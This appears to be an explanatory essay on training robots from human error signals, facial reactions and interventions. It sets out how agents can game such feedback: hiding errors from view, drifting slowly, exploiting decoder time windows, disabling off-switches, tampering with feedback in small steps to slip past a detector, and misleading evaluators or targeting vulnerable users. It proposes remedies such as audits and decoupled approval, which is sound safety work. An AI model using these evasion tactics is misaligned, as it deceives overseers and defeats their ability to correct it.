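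| What the robot does | Cost of the work | Average penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the lid down | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Leaves the gap facing the person | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Turns the gap toward the wall | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robot loses the fewest points with the hidden error unless the penalty exceeds 3 points. It can learn this without any concept of deception. If it puts cans down at various angles, it loses fewer points at some angles than at others, and it gradually uses those angles more often.

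A decoder's mistakes raise the necessary penalty. Suppose the decoder raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time when the person notices an error and 10 per cent of the time when they don't. Alarms then follow 17 per cent of hidden errors and 10 per cent of properly closed cans. The difference is only 7 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 4.3. If the decoder's rates are 60 and 40 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 15. A robot that does everything right would then lose 6 points per can to false alarms, and would score better by not working, if it had that option.

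ErrPs are hard for people to fake, which protects against dishonest observers but not against an agent that hides its errors. If the person never sees the loose lid, their brain has no error to respond to, so the agent can avoid an involuntary reaction as easily as a deliberate one.

### How a reaction can fail to appear

Turning a can around is only one way to hide an error. A robot could also make its mistakes while the person looks at their phone, or make mistakes that take expertise to recognise. Users of coding agents, for example, rarely object to security flaws.

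An agent can also avoid reactions by changing so slowly that people get used to it. Suppose a robot arm passes 20 centimetres from some glasses, and the person reacts only if it comes at least 3 centimetres closer than it did on recent passes. If the arm moves 1 centimetre closer each day, it could reach the glasses without causing a reaction. Someone who keeps the original distance in mind would object much earlier. Cui and colleagues, who trained agents on facial reactions, acknowledge that their model leaves out changes in what people expect.

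Even when people react, the agent may learn to exploit the decoder. Many ErrP decoders analyse a fixed stretch of EEG after a movement begins. If a robot arm sets off toward the correct bin and swerves a second later, the brain's response to the swerve may fall outside that stretch. A facial decoder that counts smiles as approval could reward a robot for making funny mistakes.

The person giving the signal may also game it. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a robot adapts to their reactions may change their behaviour to manipulate it, and that this could harm others in places like hospitals. For example, if a staff member frowned whenever a delivery robot entered their corridor, the robot might learn to use a busier one. Facial expressions are easy to pose, and anyone within reach can press a stop button. ErrPs are harder to produce deliberately, though a person could still spoil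 the recording by moving.

### Keeping interventions out of the reward

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to prevent an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside and sort, although the designer considers carrying more important.

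Whether it learns this depends on how it estimates value. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets for the value of an action:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the robot takes next, even if a person forced it, so forced returns lower the value of going outside. Q-learning instead uses the best action available next, so forced returns don't lower that value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa does the same after a small change to its update, which replaces the forced action with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

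The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of situations and a robot that keeps trying every action in each of them. They also assume that the designer has written a correct reward for the task and that interruptions are not part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made equally safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test for this problem in which an agent can step on a button that disables its off-switch. It lists both Sarsa and policy gradient, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, as unsafe unless modified.

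In a takeover, the person replaces the robot's action with another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analysed this more general case and found that some algorithms ignore the replacement, while others learn to avoid replacements that lower their reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that one version of Sarsa in this analysis tries to disable the off-switch.

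These guarantees don't cover RLIF, which gives the robot a reward of −1 when a person takes over. Because the takeover is part of the reward, even Q-learning would train the robot to avoid it, whether by working better or by blocking access to the controls. The same applies when designers use facial or brain reactions as reward. HIL-SERL fits the theory better because its reward depends only on whether the task succeeded, but the proofs don't cover its neural networks or continuous movements.

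Agents can also learn to seek interventions if an operator regularly finishes the job for them.

### Announcing the plan first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that tries to get the best result for a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The benefit of waiting for the person's decision is

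$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan of value $U$.

Suppose the plan is worth 2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 1.4, because they stop every bad plan. If they decide correctly 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.94. If they decide at random, waiting is worth only 0.25, so the robot does better by acting without asking. The two options are worth the same when the person decides correctly about 61 per cent of the time.

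The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off-switch working if it is uncertain about the person's wishes and the person decides well enough. If it is certain that the plan is worth 2, waiting for the person's decision can only add the risk of a mistaken refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool.

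A robot that only minimises takeovers doesn't meet these conditions, because it treats its objective as known. Jeon and colleagues' approach comes closer, because it treats pressing an off-switch as evidence about an unknown reward. The person also has to know the plan before the robot carries it out, but most reactions come afterwards. Cai and colleagues' driving simulator partly meets this requirement, because it showed supervisors the car's predicted path. An ErrP decoder with 75 per cent accuracy would pass the break-even point in the example if the robot showed its plan first and the person judged it correctly.

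### Learning from what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on comparisons when raters see only part of what the agent does. Its main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages before they reach the log the rater reads.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 2, a failure −3, and a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to repair. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0. The log is empty after either a hidden failure or a skipped installation, so the rater has to guess which occurred. A trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent, and a suspicious one puts it at 90 per cent.

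| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Comparisons by the trusting rater would train the assistant to hide errors, which is the worst of the three options. Comparisons by the suspicious rater would train it to attempt an installation it should have skipped, because an empty log looks so bad to that rater.

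Lang and colleagues describe two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent's behaviour leads the rater to overestimate its results by more than they would with the best policy. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real value to keep the rater from underestimating its results. Lang and colleagues proved that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures, unless a truly best policy looks equally good. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the exponential choice formula, observations without randomness, and a training method that treats raters as if they had seen everything.

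The proof doesn't cover ErrPs, facial reactions or takeovers, but the problem it describes applies to them too, because people can react only to what they see or infer. Suspicion could distort these reactions in the same way. If someone frowns whenever a robot works out of sight, the robot may learn to take a slower route that keeps it in view.

One remedy is to model what the rater believes. In four simulated tests, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method the rater's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three, compared with none when it lacked that information. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons left more than one possible answer. In practice, designers would have to estimate the rater's beliefs.

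### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

An agent may also be able to change the feedback itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can raise its score by moving a block.

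Their solution, decoupled approval, separates what the agent does from what the supervisor judges. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, $k$, and uses the answer to update only $k$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\tilde d$ is the feedback that reaches the agent. If the action the agent carries out moves a block and adds 10 points to the feedback, those points are credited to whichever $k$ the agent happened to ask about. Over many steps the points favour no particular action, so moving the block brings no advantage.

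| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Even without decoupling, approval of the action taken prevented most of the tampering, because the agent looked only one step ahead and had no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

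The guarantee assumes that the supervisor judges accurately and that tampering changes the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Hiding an error breaks the second assumption, because it improves the feedback only on the action that contains the error. Ordinary reactions and takeovers also can't be decoupled from the robot's action, since people respond to what the robot has just done. A designer could instead record people's reactions to a simulation of a different action, but this would take their time and would work only if the simulation made the error visible.

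The most relevant result for decoders comes from penalising detected tampering. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every case in tests on a separate agent. But when they used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. An ErrP decoder could have similar blind spots, even though an agent can influence it only through the person. High accuracy on old recordings doesn't show that a decoder will stay accurate once an agent trains against it.

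### What experiments have found

None of the experiments on ErrPs, faces or robot interventions described so far demonstrated gaming by the agent, but they also gave agents little opportunity for it. The robots in Bremen chose among three or four plainly visible movements, and Cui and colleagues' simulated taxi drove in full view. The results therefore don't show that these signals resist gaming.

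The closest robot example comes from human comparisons. Lang and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which misled human evaluators into thinking it had grasped the object.

Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For the stories, one reward was based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on ratings of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on two simple tests, because people usually checked programs with only a few simple tests. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program.

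| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

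Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the story experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the reward did not receive the story. In effect, the training made it nearly impossible to succeed honestly and rewarded arguments that only sounded convincing.

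Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, complete stories, a newer language model and prompts that asked the model to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or the training with the specialised reward. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't rerun that training.

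Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that other developers also shorten texts and that real evaluators often lack time to check long sources, and they stood by their claim that the deception was unintended. The critique makes the results for stories weak evidence about well-designed training. Those results are still relevant to learning from noticed errors, because people who watch a robot often lack information about what it did, and avoiding objections may be easier than succeeding for an agent that can't yet do the task properly.

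Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A robot might similarly learn which people rarely object and cut corners only around them.

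Because the users were simulated, this doesn't show how often it would happen with real people. But Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence from paid evaluators, accept that optimising for user feedback has caused deployed systems to mislead people. User feedback is also more like noticed errors than paid ratings are, because it comes from people using the system for their own purposes.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

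Comparisons have the same problem, as the robot hand shows, but designers have more ways to reduce it. Raters can replay a clip, see it from another angle or wait until the outcome is known, whereas an ErrP or a wince depends on what the person could see at that moment.

Demonstrations recorded before training are safer because the agent's behaviour can't affect them. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated room, an agent that copied such demonstrations tampered in 8 per cent of episodes and earned 14.0 points, close to the score of the agent that couldn't change its own reward. The recordings can still contain mistakes, and an agent that infers a reward from them may exploit errors in that reward.

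Corrections are more vulnerable to unnoticed errors than recorded demonstrations are, because people give them only when they step in. If nobody notices a loose lid, HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, has nothing to copy and the fault remains. RLIF may leave the fault too, but it also favours hidden errors over visible ones, because it penalises takeovers and only visible errors are likely to cause them.

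### Audits and delayed review

In the paint can example, an inspector could open a randomly chosen share $q$ of the cans after the robot has finished. If the inspector never misses a loose lid, the robot's chance of a penalty for a hidden error rises from 0.1 to $0.1 + 0.9q$. With a penalty of 1 point, inspecting more than 22 per cent of the cans makes proper work the robot's best option. Inspecting 5 per cent lowers the penalty needed from 3 points to just over 2.

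Inspections can be rarer if errors found this way carry a larger penalty. With 2 per cent of cans inspected, an extra penalty of just over 11 points would be enough. But the robot would receive that penalty for only about one in 56 hidden errors, so it would learn slowly, and a mistaken inspection would penalise it heavily.

Audits have to be unpredictable to the agent and cover enough people, since an agent may behave badly only with a few. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. The inspector also needs evidence the agent can't alter, such as what they see when they open the can, rather than a log written by the robot.

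Some errors become visible only later, for instance when the paint has dried out. Reviewers can catch them if the system has recorded which action caused them. The designer should then attach the penalty to that action, not to whatever the robot is doing when the reviewer finds the problem. Otherwise, with a discount of 0.99 per step, a penalty that arrives 500 steps late would lose more than 99 per cent of its effect.

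Reviewers could catch drift that is too slow to notice from day to day by comparing a recent recording of the robot with a fixed standard, such as a recording from its first week. To limit manipulation by observers, designers could cap how much any one person's reactions affect the policy.

Designers can also keep some signals out of training. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. The agent then gets no reward for evading the detector. But if designers keep retraining until a version passes, they may select one whose errors the detector misses.
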